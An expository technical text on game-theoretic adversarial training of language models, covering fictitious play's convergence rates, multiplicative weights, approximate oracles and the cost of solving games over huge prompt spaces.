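Fictitious play differs from alternating best response only in that each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves, weighted equally, rather than just the latest one. Each player acts as if the opponent were using one fixed mixed strategy and estimates that strategy from the past moves. According to Roughgarden, George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949 as a way to compute equilibria on a computer.

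Let $x_t$ be the share of the first $t$ rounds in which the defender used each of its options, and $y_t$ the same for the attacker. In round $t+1$ the players choose

$$d_{t+1}\in\arg\min_d M(d,y_t),\qquad a_{t+1}\in\arg\max_a M(x_t,a),$$

and the averages become

$$x_{t+1}=\frac{t}{t+1}\,x_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\,d_{t+1},\qquad y_{t+1}=\frac{t}{t+1}\,y_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\,a_{t+1}.$$

Here $d_{t+1}$ and $a_{t+1}$ are the strategies that play that one option with certainty. For a developer, the first rule means training each new model on all the attacks found so far. The second means searching for the prompt that works best on average against all the earlier models, so the developer has to keep those models.

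### Ten rounds by hand

Suppose the defender breaks ties in favour of B and the attacker in favour of Y. Before the first round there is no history of play, so all actions tie and the players start with B and Y.

In round 2, the defender has seen only Y, which never succeeds against A, so it picks A. The attacker has seen only B, so it stays with Y. In round 3, the defender has still seen only Y and picks A again. The attacker has now seen A and B once each. Against that record X would succeed with probability 0.3 and Y with probability 0.15, so it switches to X. In round 4, the defender has seen one X and two Ys. Both of its defences would have failed with probability 0.2, and the tie goes to B. The first ten rounds are:

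| Round | Defence | Attack | Share of A so far | Share of X so far | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | Y | 0 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 2 | A | Y | 0.50 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 3 | A | X | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.200 |
| 4 | B | X | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| 5 | B | X | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| 6 | B | X | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.100 |
| 7 | B | Y | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.086 |
| 8 | B | Y | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| 9 | B | Y | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.067 |
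| 10 | B | Y | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.060 |

At equilibrium both shares are one third. The defender's share reaches one third after round 6 but then moves away, because the attacker has used X two thirds of the time so far and B is still the better reply to that record. Between rounds 6 and 10, the worst case of the defender's average rises from 0.2 to 0.24, even though the gap falls from 0.1 to 0.06. The gap can shrink while the defence gets worse because it measures both players together.

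The gap can rise from one round to the next, as it does from 0.05 in round 12 to 0.069 in round 13. Over more rounds it trends downward, and after 100 rounds it is 0.027, with shares of 0.29 for A and 0.31 for X.

The choices in individual rounds never settle. From round 4 the defender plays B ten times in a row, then A seven times, B 23 times, A 14 times and B 37 times. The runs get longer because each new round has less influence as the record grows. In every round the defender still plays either A, which has a worst case of 0.6, or B, which has a worst case of 0.3. Only the average over rounds approaches the equilibrium. This leaves open how a developer would deploy an average of many models.

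### Robinson's bound and Karlin's conjecture

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every zero-sum game with finitely many options. Her proof removes one option at a time from the game. As Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, point out, it also gives a speed. If the players have $m$ and $n$ options, then

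$$\mathrm{gap}(x_t,y_t)=O\!\left(t^{-1/(m+n-2)}\right).$$

The $O$ means that the gap is at most a constant times the expression in brackets, where the constant can depend on the game but not on the number of rounds. Later papers credit the explicit rate to Harold Shapiro's 1958 work.

When each player has two options, the exponent is 1/2, so the gap in the small game shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt t$. The bound weakens quickly as options are added. With ten options each, the exponent is 1/18, and reaching a gap of 0.1 could take $10^{18}$ rounds, ignoring the constant.

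Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$ in games of every size. There were good reasons to believe him. Daskalakis and Pan mention that close relatives of fictitious play achieve this rate, and that the gap shrinks even faster, like $1/t$, in a version where the players adjust continuously instead of in rounds. In their preliminary simulations on random games, the rate also looked like $t^{-1/2}$.

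Daskalakis and Pan nevertheless found a counterexample in a simple game with $n$ defences and $n$ attacks. Each attack always succeeds against the defence with the same number and always fails against the others. At equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random. They show that fictitious play can approach this equilibrium as slowly as $t^{-1/n}$ if ties are broken in the way that most slows convergence.

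In the slow run with three options, the attacker repeats attack 3 while the defender uses only defences 1 and 2, until the defender has used all three defences equally often. Every attack is then equally good, so whoever breaks the ties can restrict both players to options 1 and 2 and have them play a slow two-option game. That game continues until the attacker has used all three attacks equally often, and the pattern can then begin again on a larger scale. A four-option game can contain a slow three-option game in the same way, and so on.

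The trick depends on ties throughout play. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono showed in 2021 that the same game converges at Karlin's rate if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. Their result covers every game in which each attack works against exactly one defence and each defence fails against exactly one attack, even if the success probabilities differ. The small game with A and B is one of these. So the slow convergence that Daskalakis and Pan found came from how ties were broken, and no developer would break them to delay training. This left open whether Karlin was right about games in which ties follow a fixed rule or never occur.

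Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, answered that he was not. Wang gives a game with ten options per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap shrinks only like $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that $t^{-1/3}$ is no limit. For every whole number $k\ge2$ they construct a game with

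$$n_k=(k+1)^2-5$$

options per player in which the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/k}$. Both players have to start with a particular option. After that, each has a single best response in every round, so no tie-breaking rule can speed up play. Since $k$ can be as large as one likes, there is no exponent that works for all zero-sum games.

### How a fixed game can slow play down

Both of these constructions start from rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game is symmetric, so if both players begin with the same choice and break ties between equally good choices in the same way, they make the same choice in every round.

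Give each option a score equal to the total payoff it would have earned against all the opponent's past choices. Each player picks the option with the highest score. The duality gap after $t$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{gap}=\frac{2\times\text{top score}}{t},$$

so convergence is slow when the top score keeps rising quickly.

In plain rock-paper-scissors, the top score rises more and more slowly. An option draws against itself, so its score does not change while both players repeat it. The top score can rise only when play switches to another option, and then by at most 1. According to Wang, one player's choices come in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. After $r$ runs, $t=r^2$ rounds have passed and the top score is roughly proportional to $r$. The gap is therefore of the order of $r/r^2=1/r=t^{-1/2}$.

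Fictitious play slows down only if the runs stay short. Wang keeps them short by coupling three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long time, then moves to the second, the third, and back to the first. The payoffs between copies undo enough of each copy's progress that its runs are shorter when play returns than when play left.

Abernethy and colleagues need only one copy of rock-paper-scissors, to which they add options that reset it. The differences between the scores of rock, paper and scissors determine how long the runs are. The reset restores the differences from an earlier stage, when the runs were shorter, but leaves all three scores higher than they were then. Play then repeats the same quick rise from a higher starting point.

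The effect on the rate follows from some counting. Call one round trip through rock, paper and scissors a lap. The length of a lap grows in proportion to its number, and each lap raises the top score by about 1. If a reset did nothing but wait, play would continue through ever longer laps. Instead, in stage $q$ of the enlarged game, play runs through laps $q$ to $2q-1$, and the reset then takes it back to lap $q+1$. The $q$ laps raise the top score by about $q$ and last for a number of rounds of the order of $q^2$. The reset takes about as long again. After $Q$ stages the top score is of the order of $Q^2$ and the number of rounds is of the order of $Q^3$, so

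$$\mathrm{gap}\approx\frac{Q^2}{Q^3}=\frac1Q\approx t^{-1/3}.$$

In plain rock-paper-scissors, a top score of $Q^2$ would take about $Q^4$ rounds.

The payoffs are fixed before play begins, so they alone must make the added options best responses at the right moments. One added option acts as a detector for the end of the stage. Its score stays just below the highest until the last lap is over, then becomes the highest for one round. Playing it in that round gives the first reset option the highest score. The first group of reset options lowers the scores of all the original options, which keeps them out of play, and the second group raises those scores again until they have the pattern needed for the next stage.

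The construction can be repeated with the enlarged game in place of rock-paper-scissors. Each repetition lowers the exponent, from 1/3 to 1/4, then 1/5, and so on. Moving from order $j$ to order $j+1$ adds one detector and two groups of $j+1$ reset options. Adding the three original options and a set-up option that both players use only in the first round gives the count of $(k+1)^2-5$. Abernethy and colleagues developed the construction partly in exchanges with ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step.

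Two questions remain open. The first is how slowly fictitious play can converge in a game with $n$ options when ties follow a fixed rule. For the constructed game with 76 options, the exponent is 1/8, while Robinson's bound guarantees only 1/150, and the exponent for the worst game of that size could lie anywhere between. The second is which games allow fictitious play to converge at Karlin's rate. The proven cases include games in which each attack matches one defence. In 2025, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras, Sim and Wibisono also proved the rate for generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors, provided that both players start alike and settle ties by the same rule. So rock-paper-scissors is not slow in itself, and the delay in the constructed games comes from what they add to it.

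### From exponents to rounds

If the gap after $t$ rounds is $t^{-1/k}$, a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes $\varepsilon^{-k}$ rounds. The table omits constant factors, which depend on the game. A gap of 0.1 is a modest target, since it only guarantees that the defence's worst case is at most ten percentage points above the value of the game.

| Rate | Options per player | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
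|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-1/2}$ | 4 | $10^2$ | $10^4$ |
| $t^{-1/3}$ | 11 | $10^3$ | $10^6$ |
| $t^{-1/4}$ | 20 | $10^4$ | $10^8$ |
| $t^{-1/8}$ | 76 | $10^8$ | $10^{16}$ |

If a round of training took an hour, reaching the first target would take four days at $t^{-1/2}$, six weeks at $t^{-1/3}$ and more than 11,000 years at $t^{-1/8}$. A game with 76 options is much smaller than a game over prompts.

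The constants can change these figures greatly. The game with A and B reaches a gap of 0.1 in round 6, not round 100, because its constant is about a quarter, but the constant could be large in other games. For the slow games, the theorem gives the exponent for each fixed $k$ but allows the constant to vary with $k$, so $10^8$ shows how the number of rounds needed grows and is not a prediction for the game with 76 options.

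### Choosing the weight of each round

Fictitious play always gives the newest choice a weight of $1/(t+1)$ in the average, even when another weight would work better. Markakis and Santorinaios propose a variant, Almost Greedy Fictitious Play, that chooses the weight in each round. It finds both players' best responses as usual, then picks the weight that minimizes the duality gap of the new averages.

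A purely greedy version can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with rock. Paper is the best response, and the best weight for it is 2/3. Against the resulting mixture of rock and paper, paper and scissors do equally well. If the tie is broken in favour of paper, any further move toward paper increases the gap, so the best weight is zero and play stops changing. Markakis and Santorinaios therefore set a small minimum weight $\delta$, which moves play past the tie. However, the gap then stops falling at a level that depends on $\delta$. With $\delta=10^{-4}$, it levelled off slightly below 0.01.

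Markakis and Santorinaios state that the gap shrinks like $1/(\kappa T)$ after $T$ rounds, where $\kappa$ depends on the game. This would be a large improvement on $t^{-1/2}$, but their definition of $\kappa$ does not match their proof. For each pair of strategies that is not an equilibrium, they divide the margin by which the best responses beat the next-best options by the gap. They define $\kappa$ as the largest value of this ratio, but the proof needs a lower bound on the ratio that holds in every round, which means the smallest value.

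The smallest value over all pairs is zero even in the game with A and B. If the defender always plays A and the attacker uses X just over a third of the time, the defender's two options are almost equally good, so the margin is close to zero, while the gap is about 0.4. With $\kappa=0$, the bound gives no guarantee. Considering only the pairs that the method visits might repair the proof, but Markakis and Santorinaios say that they could not bound $\kappa$, so the evidence for the $1/T$ rate comes from their experiments.

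In those experiments, the gap shrank roughly like $n/T$ on random games with 50 and 500 options per player, where $n$ is the number of options. On a game with 50 options, the new method reached a gap of $10^{-4}$ in just over 4 seconds, compared with about 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play.

This advantage probably would not carry over to prompts. If we again ignore constants, $n/T$ is smaller than $1/\sqrt T$ only after $n^2$ rounds, so the new method takes longer to overtake the old one when there are more options. Finding the best weight also requires computing the gap for many candidate weights, about 50 in the experiments at full precision. Each computation is fast with a payoff table in memory, but without one it requires a new search for the best attack on a slightly different mixture of models, and this search is the compute-intensive part of adversarial training.

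### Worst-case games and prompt games

Robinson's theorem implies that fictitious play will approach an equilibrium in a prompt game if prompts have a maximum length and the developer can choose among finitely many models. But her bound on the speed has no practical use. With $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens, her upper limit on the number of rounds needed to reach a gap of 0.1 has more than $10^{94}$ digits.

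The slow games rule out a better guarantee of the form "after this many rounds the gap is below 0.1" with the same exponent for every game. A developer who has run fictitious play for a thousand rounds can't infer from the number of rounds alone that the models are close to an equilibrium. Roughgarden's lectures still listed as an open question whether fictitious play is fast in all zero-sum games when ties are settled consistently. The results show that it isn't, as measured by the duality gap.

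These examples do not show that fictitious play is slow on prompt games. Abernethy and colleagues chose every payoff so that the detector and the reset options would be played in exactly the right order, in infinitely many stages. Nothing suggests that attack success rates on language models are arranged this way. Daskalakis and Pan observed convergence rates close to Karlin's $t^{-1/2}$ on random games, as did Markakis and Santorinaios, although nobody has proved that rate for random games.

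Random games are a poor model of prompts too. In a random game, the success of one attack is independent of the success of another, whereas two wordings of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The cases where fictitious play is proven to be fast are no better a model, because they match each attack with a single defence, and an attack on a language model often works against several versions of it. None of these papers measures fictitious play on a language model, and its speed in a real prompt game is unknown.

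The theorems also assume exact payoffs and exact best responses. In practice, a developer estimates success probabilities from a limited number of attempts, and neither training a model nor searching for prompts finds an exact best response. These errors could stop the averages from reaching an equilibrium. They could also speed up convergence by disrupting the precise timing that the slow games depend on, as the minimum weight $\delta$ disrupts a tie. Alternating best response did better in the experiment on handwritten digits when each response was less exact, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

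Methods based on fictitious play have succeeded in games too large to write down. Markakis and Santorinaios mention that one was part of the system that reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II. However, strong play against people is weaker evidence than a small duality gap, because human opponents may never find the best response. For a developer who wants a guarantee, the simplest remedy is a smoothed version of fictitious play, described by Roughgarden, in which each player randomises and favours the options with better records instead of always choosing the single best one. This version has a proven convergence rate of $t^{-1/2}$ in every finite zero-sum game.

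## How much work do methods with a proven rate need?

The $t^{-1/2}$ rate of smoothed fictitious play follows from a more general result about no-regret algorithms. A no-regret algorithm chooses among options in each round so that its average result approaches that of the best fixed option in hindsight. Roughgarden shows that each player in smoothed fictitious play runs a no-regret algorithm, a form of multiplicative weights. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, so even a game over prompts needs only thousands of rounds, and the obstacle is the amount of work in each round.

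### Regret and the duality gap

Suppose that in round $t$ the defender uses the mixed strategy $x^{(t)}$ and the attacker uses $y^{(t)}$. After $T$ rounds, the attacker's regret is the extra success per round it would have had by sending the single best attack every time:

$$R_{\text{att}}=\max_a\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T M(x^{(t)},a)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T M(x^{(t)},y^{(t)}).$$

The defender's regret is the amount by which the best single defence would have lowered the success rate:

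$$R_{\text{def}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T M(x^{(t)},y^{(t)})-\min_d\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T M(d,y^{(t)}).$$

Regret compares a player with one fixed option because no rule can keep up with the best sequence of options. If an opponent tosses a coin each round to decide which of two options will work, a player who chooses before the toss is right half the time, while the best sequence in hindsight is right every time.

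When we add the two regrets, the success rate that actually occurred cancels out. Averaging $M(x^{(t)},a)$ over the rounds gives the same number as playing $a$ against the average strategy $\bar x$, and likewise for $\bar y$, so

$$R_{\text{att}}+R_{\text{def}}=\max_a M(\bar x,a)-\min_d M(d,\bar y)=\mathrm{gap}(\bar x,\bar y).$$

If each player's regret is at most $\varepsilon/2$, the average strategies have a duality gap of at most $\varepsilon$ and are therefore an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, used a similar argument in a short proof of the minimax theorem. No-regret algorithms can make the gap arbitrarily small, so the best payoff a player can guarantee is the same whether that player moves first or second.

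### Multiplicative weights

A defender with $n$ options gives each of them a weight, which starts at 1. Each round has three steps:

1. The defender picks an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
2. It finds out how often the attacker's strategy in that round would have succeeded against every one of its options, including those it did not pick.
3. It multiplies the weight of each option $d$ by $e^{-\eta M(d,y^{(t)})}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning.

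Defences that fail more often lose weight faster. An attacker does the same with a plus sign in the exponent.

The proof that this works follows the total weight. When the defender has a bad round, most of its weight was on defences that failed, so the total shrinks a lot. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best single defence, so the defender cannot have many more failures than that defence. In symbols, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that each round multiplies the total by at most $e^{-\eta M(x^{(t)},y^{(t)})+\eta^2/8}$. The total starts at $n$, and after $T$ rounds it is at least $e^{-\eta\sum_t M(d,y^{(t)})}$ for every $d$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta T$ gives

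$$R_{\text{def}}\le\frac{\ln n}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{8}.$$

The best choice is $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln n/T}$, which makes the bound $\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$. The regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ after

$$T=\frac{\ln n}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. The bound that Freund and Schapire give, $\sqrt{2\ln n/T}+\ln n/T$, has a larger constant and requires a little over four times as many rounds.

In the game with defences A and B, where attack X succeeds only against A (with probability 0.6) and Y only against B (with probability 0.3), the formula gives 35 rounds for $\varepsilon=0.1$, with $\eta\approx0.4$. Let the attacker send the best attack against the defender's current mixture in every round. The defender starts half and half, so the attacker sends X. The weight of A falls to $e^{-0.24}\approx0.79$, the weight of B stays at 1, and the probability of A drops to $0.79/1.79\approx0.44$. The first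 eight rounds are:

| Round | Probability of A | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | X |
| 2 | 0.44 | X |
| 3 | 0.38 | X |
| 4 | 0.33 | Y |
| 5 | 0.35 | X |
| 6 | 0.30 | Y |
| 7 | 0.33 | Y |
| 8 | 0.35 | X |

From round 5 on, the attacker repeats X, Y, Y, which matches the proportions of its equilibrium mixture, and the defender stays close to its own equilibrium probability of one third. After 35 rounds the gap between the averages is 0.023, below the guaranteed 0.1. Fictitious play had a gap of 0.027 after 100 rounds.

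### Rounds are cheap and weights are not

The natural logarithm of $10^{94}$, the number of 20-token prompts, is about 216. An attacker with a weight on every prompt would therefore bring its regret down to 0.1 in about 11,000 rounds, and each extra token in the prompt length would add only about 540 rounds. But every round requires updating $10^{94}$ weights, one for each entry in a row of the payoff table, so nobody could complete even one round.

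A defender with a weight on each of the $2^{10^{94}}$ possible rules for answering or refusing would be even worse off. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. That logarithm is close to $10^{94}$, so the defender could not finish the rounds even if each one took negligible computation.

Randomness helps with payoff tables that are large but not astronomical. *A sublinear-time randomized approximation algorithm for matrix games* (Khachiyan and Grigoriadis, 1995) gives a method that solves a game approximately without reading most of its table. In each round, each player draws one option from its mixture and the opponent updates its weights against that option alone, so the round reads only one row and one column. For a fixed accuracy, a game with $n$ and $m$ options takes an expected time proportional to $(n+m)\log(n+m)$, although the table has $nm$ entries.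 If both players had a million options, the table would have $10^{12}$ entries, and the method would read roughly three billion of them for a gap of 0.1, ignoring constants. The paper also shows that a method without randomness has to read a fixed fraction of the table in the worst case.

*Variance Reduction for Matrix Games* (Carmon, Jin and colleagues, 2019) improved the running time when the required accuracy is high, but its method takes at least as long as reading every nonzero entry of the payoff matrix once.

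Hazan and Koren (2015) point out in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* that any method that only looks up payoffs needs time at least proportional to the number of options $N$, which for prompts means at least $10^{94}$ steps. To see why, suppose every prompt fails against every defence, except perhaps one that always succeeds. The value of the game is 1 if that prompt exists and 0 if it doesn't, and a developer who tests prompts one at a time may have to test nearly all of them to find out. Even perfect best-response finders for both players only reduce the worst case to about $\sqrt N$.

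### Good strategies can be short

The solution itself does not have to be long. Lipton and Young prove in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* that each player can get within $\varepsilon$ of the value of the game by choosing uniformly from a list of

$$k=\frac{\ln c}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

options, where $c$ is the number of options the opponent has and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The list may contain the same option more than once. Roughgarden credits Althöfer with an independent proof.

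The proof works by drawing the list of $k$ defences at random from the defender's optimal mixed strategy. An attack's average success rate against these defences will usually be close to its average against the optimal strategy. The chance that it is higher by more than $\varepsilon$ is less than $e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$, which equals $1/c$ for this $k$. There are $c$ attacks, so the expected number that exceed this margin is less than one. The number of such attacks is always a whole number, so it must be zero for some lists.

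If an attacker can choose from $10^{94}$ prompts, about 11,000 models are enough to hold every attack to within 0.1 of the game's value, however many models the developer could have trained. An attacker facing 1,000 defences needs only about 350 prompts. The proof doesn't show how to find these models or prompts, because it draws them from an optimal strategy that nobody knows. It does show that the difficulty in solving a prompt game lies in finding good options, which is much harder than storing them.

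### A thousand defences and a perfect attack finder

Only one player needs to keep weights. Suppose the developer, who plays the defender, has 1,000 fixed defences, such as different combinations of models and filters, and a perfect attack finder that returns the most successful prompt against any mixture of them. The developer keeps one weight for each defence. In each round, the attack finder responds to the current mixture, and the developer measures how often the new prompt succeeds against each defence and updates the weights.

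The attacker then has no regret at all. In every round it does at least as well as any fixed attack would have done, so it also does at least as well over all the rounds together. The gap is therefore no larger than the defender's regret, which is at most 0.1 after

$$\frac{\ln 1000}{2\times0.1^2}\approx350$$

rounds. The number of prompts does not appear in this formula. It would be 350 for prompts of 20 tokens or 20,000.

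Freund and Schapire also use weights for one player and best responses for the other. They point out that the second player's average strategy is sparse because each round adds at most one new option. The attacker's near-optimal mixture therefore has about 350 prompts, the same number as in Lipton and Young's theorem, but here the procedure also produces the list of prompts.

The measurements are feasible. With 350,000 pairs of prompt and defence, 100 attempts at each would take 35 million model responses. If every estimated success probability is within $\delta$ of the truth, the errors add at most $2\delta$ to the gap. Finding attacks is the hard part, since the attack finder must search all possible prompts for the one that works best against a weighted mixture of 1,000 systems.

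The developer gets a mixture of these 1,000 defences that is within 0.1 of the best one. If one prompt breaks all of them, the value of this game is 1 and the solution is worthless. This could easily happen with similar models trained in the same way.

### A known list of attacks

The roles can be reversed if the developer has a list of $m$ known attacks and can retrain the model. The training procedure keeps a weight on each attack and raises the weights of attacks that succeed. The defender's best response is then a model trained on the weighted list. This looks much more like ordinary adversarial training, and it needs no attack finder because the list is short enough to check in full.

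*Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015) analyses a classifier whose adversary sees each input and replaces it with one of at most $m$ corrupted versions, all of which the learner knows in advance. The learner must predict the label of the original input. A filter that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless ones would fit this model if every request had a known set of possible disguises.

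Their algorithm keeps separate weights for each training example, one for each of its corrupted versions. When the current classifier gets a version wrong, the weight of that version grows by a factor $1+\eta$. The learner then calls an oracle, an idealised procedure that returns the classifier with the fewest errors on the weighted data. Feige and colleagues prove that the average strategies of both sides are within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on a training set $S$ after

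$$T\ge\frac{4|S|\ln m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. With 10,000 examples, 100 versions of each and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem asks for about 18 million retrainings.

This number is much larger than necessary if $\varepsilon$ refers to the average error per example. The adversary chooses a version of each example separately, so its total regret is the sum of its regrets on the individual examples, and dividing by $|S|$ gives an average that does not grow with the training set. Their own regret bound then requires only $4\ln m/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, or about 1,800 in this case. That is still a lot of retraining for a large model, but it might be feasible for a small filter.

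A second theorem covers inputs that were not in the training set. If the sample has at least $\varepsilon^{-4}\log(|H|/\delta)$ examples, where $|H|$ is the number of available classifiers, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error on new inputs is within $\varepsilon$ of the error on the sample, with the adversary corrupting both. For a neural network with 100 million weights of 16 bits each, the theorem requires more than ten trillion examples at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Bounds that count classifiers this way are usually far too pessimistic for neural networks, so the figure mainly shows that the theorem cannot be used to guarantee a network's error on new inputs.

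The new inputs must also come with the same known set of corruptions. The guarantee for a filter trained this way covers requests it has never seen, but only in disguises from that set.

### When best responses are only approximate

Real training does not find the best model, so a guarantee that assumes the best response may only partly hold. *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (2014) shows that an approximate oracle, which returns a good response rather than the best one, is enough when the problem is convex. In a convex problem, any average of two solutions is also a solution, and its loss is no greater than the average of their losses. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, drop the convexity requirement by allowing the answer to be a mixture of solutions.

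They assume $m$ loss functions with values between 0 and 1, one for each known way in which the data can go wrong. Their oracle takes any weighting of these losses and returns a solution whose weighted loss is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest possible, where $\alpha\ge1$. After $T$ rounds of multiplicative weights, drawing one of the $T$ solutions at random has a worst-case expected loss of at most

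$$\alpha\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{T}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the worst-case loss of the best single solution. The proof also works with the value $v$ of the game in place of $\tau$, which gives a stronger comparison because $v$ is never larger than $\tau$. In the game with A and B, $v$ is 0.2 and $\tau$ is 0.3.

The oracle's error affects the final guarantee but does not accumulate over the rounds. Chen and colleagues note that the same holds for an oracle with an additive error $\delta$. The argument also works with the roles reversed, when the defender keeps the weights and the attack search is imperfect. The table shows the guaranteed worst case of the average defence, with an example for $v=0.2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\alpha=2$.

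| Imperfect step | Size of the error | Guaranteed worst case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | loss within $\delta$ of the lowest | $v+\delta+\varepsilon$ | 0.4 |
| Retraining | loss at most $\alpha$ times the lowest | $\alpha v+\varepsilon$ | 0.5 |
| Attack search | success within $\delta$ of the highest | $v+\delta+\varepsilon$ | 0.4 |
| Attack search | success at least $1/\alpha$ of the highest | $\alpha(v+\varepsilon)$ | 0.6 |

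The two kinds of error have similar formulas, but a developer can detect only one of them. With a known list of attacks, the developer can test the finished mixture on every attack and find its worst case, whatever the oracle's quality, so poor retraining shows up as a bad score. A poor attack search produces a falsely good score, because the attacks it missed aren't included in any measurement. Calculating $\delta$ or $\alpha$ for an attack search requires knowing the best attack.

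The guarantee covers the mixture, not any single model in it. Chen and colleagues prove that finding a single solution with a comparable guarantee is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method, even with an exact oracle and a modest number of losses. Classifiers are an exception when the loss is convex in the prediction, as most training losses are. Averaging the predictions of all $T$ networks then gives a single classifier that does at least as well as drawing one of the networks at random.

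The experiments used images of handwritten digits with sets of four kinds of distortion. After 50 rounds, the better version of the method had a worst-case loss between 1.25 and 1.31 when it drew one of its 50 networks at random, and between 0.19 and 0.34 when it averaged their predictions. Adjusting the weights on the distortions gave clearly better results than keeping them equal. The theorem assumes losses of at most 1, and the losses from random draws exceed that, so the bound would need rescaling.

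A developer could average several language models' next-token probabilities, but the guarantee doesn't carry over directly, because an attack's success depends on the whole response and its success rate is not in general a convex function of those probabilities. The guarantee therefore still requires the developer to keep all the models and draw one for each attempt.

### Neural network training as an oracle

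Chen and colleagues state that they have no guarantee for neural network training and assume that it finds an $\alpha$-approximate solution for every weighting of the losses. Training follows the slope of the loss downhill from its starting point, and in a non-convex problem it can stop far from the best solution. A developer who reaches an attack success rate of 0.1 on a weighted list doesn't know whether the best possible model would reach 0.09, which makes $\alpha$ about 1.1, or 0.001, which makes it 100.

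The multiplicative form of the assumption is especially demanding when good defences exist. If some model would stop every attack on the list, the lowest possible loss is zero, and $\alpha$ times zero is zero, so an oracle with any finite $\alpha$ would have to return a perfect model in every round. The additive form is more realistic here, and it also allows an occasional failure. The errors enter the bound only through their average over all rounds, so one bad training run in 350 adds at most 1/350 to the worst case.

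Developers also usually continue training the previous model for a limited number of steps in each round instead of starting from scratch, which may leave it far from the best response to the attacker's new weights. The gap can still be small, because it depends only on the two players' regrets, and a player can have low regret without ever playing a best response. Gradient descent in small steps is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is convex in the model's parameters. That proof does not apply to neural networks, whose loss is not convex, so a developer would have to measure the model's regret instead. This requires knowing how well the best fixed model would have done against the same attacks, and no known training method is guaranteed to find that model.

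## Does a perfect attack finder remove the cost of a huge prompt space?

Real training and attack searches miss the best response by an unknown amount. Hazan and Koren prove that solving a game with $N$ options per player can take about $\sqrt N$ steps even if a developer can find the best defence against any mixture of attacks, or the best attack against any mixture of defences, in a single step. For the $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens, that is about $10^{47}$ steps.

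### The two oracles

In their model the players don't know the payoff table and can learn about it only through two kinds of oracle:

- A value oracle takes one defence $d$ and one attack $a$ and returns $M(d,a)$.
- A best-response oracle takes a mixed strategy of the opponent and returns a single option that does best against it. If several options tie, it may return any of them.

The attacker's best-response oracle is the perfect attack finder, and the defender's is the perfect training procedure. Each call to either oracle takes constant time.

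The caller has to write the mixed strategy as a list of options and their probabilities. For a very similar oracle, *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) counts one unit of time for each call and one for each entry written or changed. Writing a mixture of 1,000 defences therefore takes 1,000 units the first time, but adding another defence takes only one more.

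With these oracles, we can check a solution by computing its duality gap, which takes only two calls and some payoff lookups. Finding a pair of strategies with a small gap takes much more computation.

### Reaching an equilibrium in about √N time

Hazan and Koren give a method that finds an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of any such game, with high probability, in time

$$\frac{\sqrt N}{\varepsilon^2},$$

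ignoring constants and logarithms. Payoffs must lie between 0 and 1.

Each player runs a no-regret algorithm that uses leaders, where the leader after each round is the option that would have done best against all the opponent's moves so far. One oracle call finds the leader, and fictitious play would choose it next. Always playing the latest leader can fail because the leader may change every round. But if only a few options ever lead, a player can keep weights on only those, and the player's regret then depends on the number of leaders and not on $N$.

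There may be too many leaders for this, so the method adds random guessing. It has three parts:

1. The player draws a little more than $\sqrt N$ options at random and keeps weights on them.
2. It also keeps weights on the options that have led recently.
3. A further pair of weights decides which of these two groups to follow in each round.

We can see why this works if we rank the leaders by the last round in which each led. The random sample almost certainly contains one of the last $\sqrt N$ leaders on this ranking. With a million options, for example, each draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting one of the last thousand leaders, so 5,000 draws miss all of them less than 1% of the time. When this sampled leader, $z$, leads for the last time, it is the best of all options up to that point, so until then the player only has to do as well as the best option in its sample. After that,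 at most $\sqrt N$ different leaders appear, and the second group of weights can handle them.

Updating the whole sample in every round would take about $\sqrt N$ steps per round. The method updates one randomly chosen weight instead and makes the change correspondingly larger. This keeps each round short but raises the number of rounds to about $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$.

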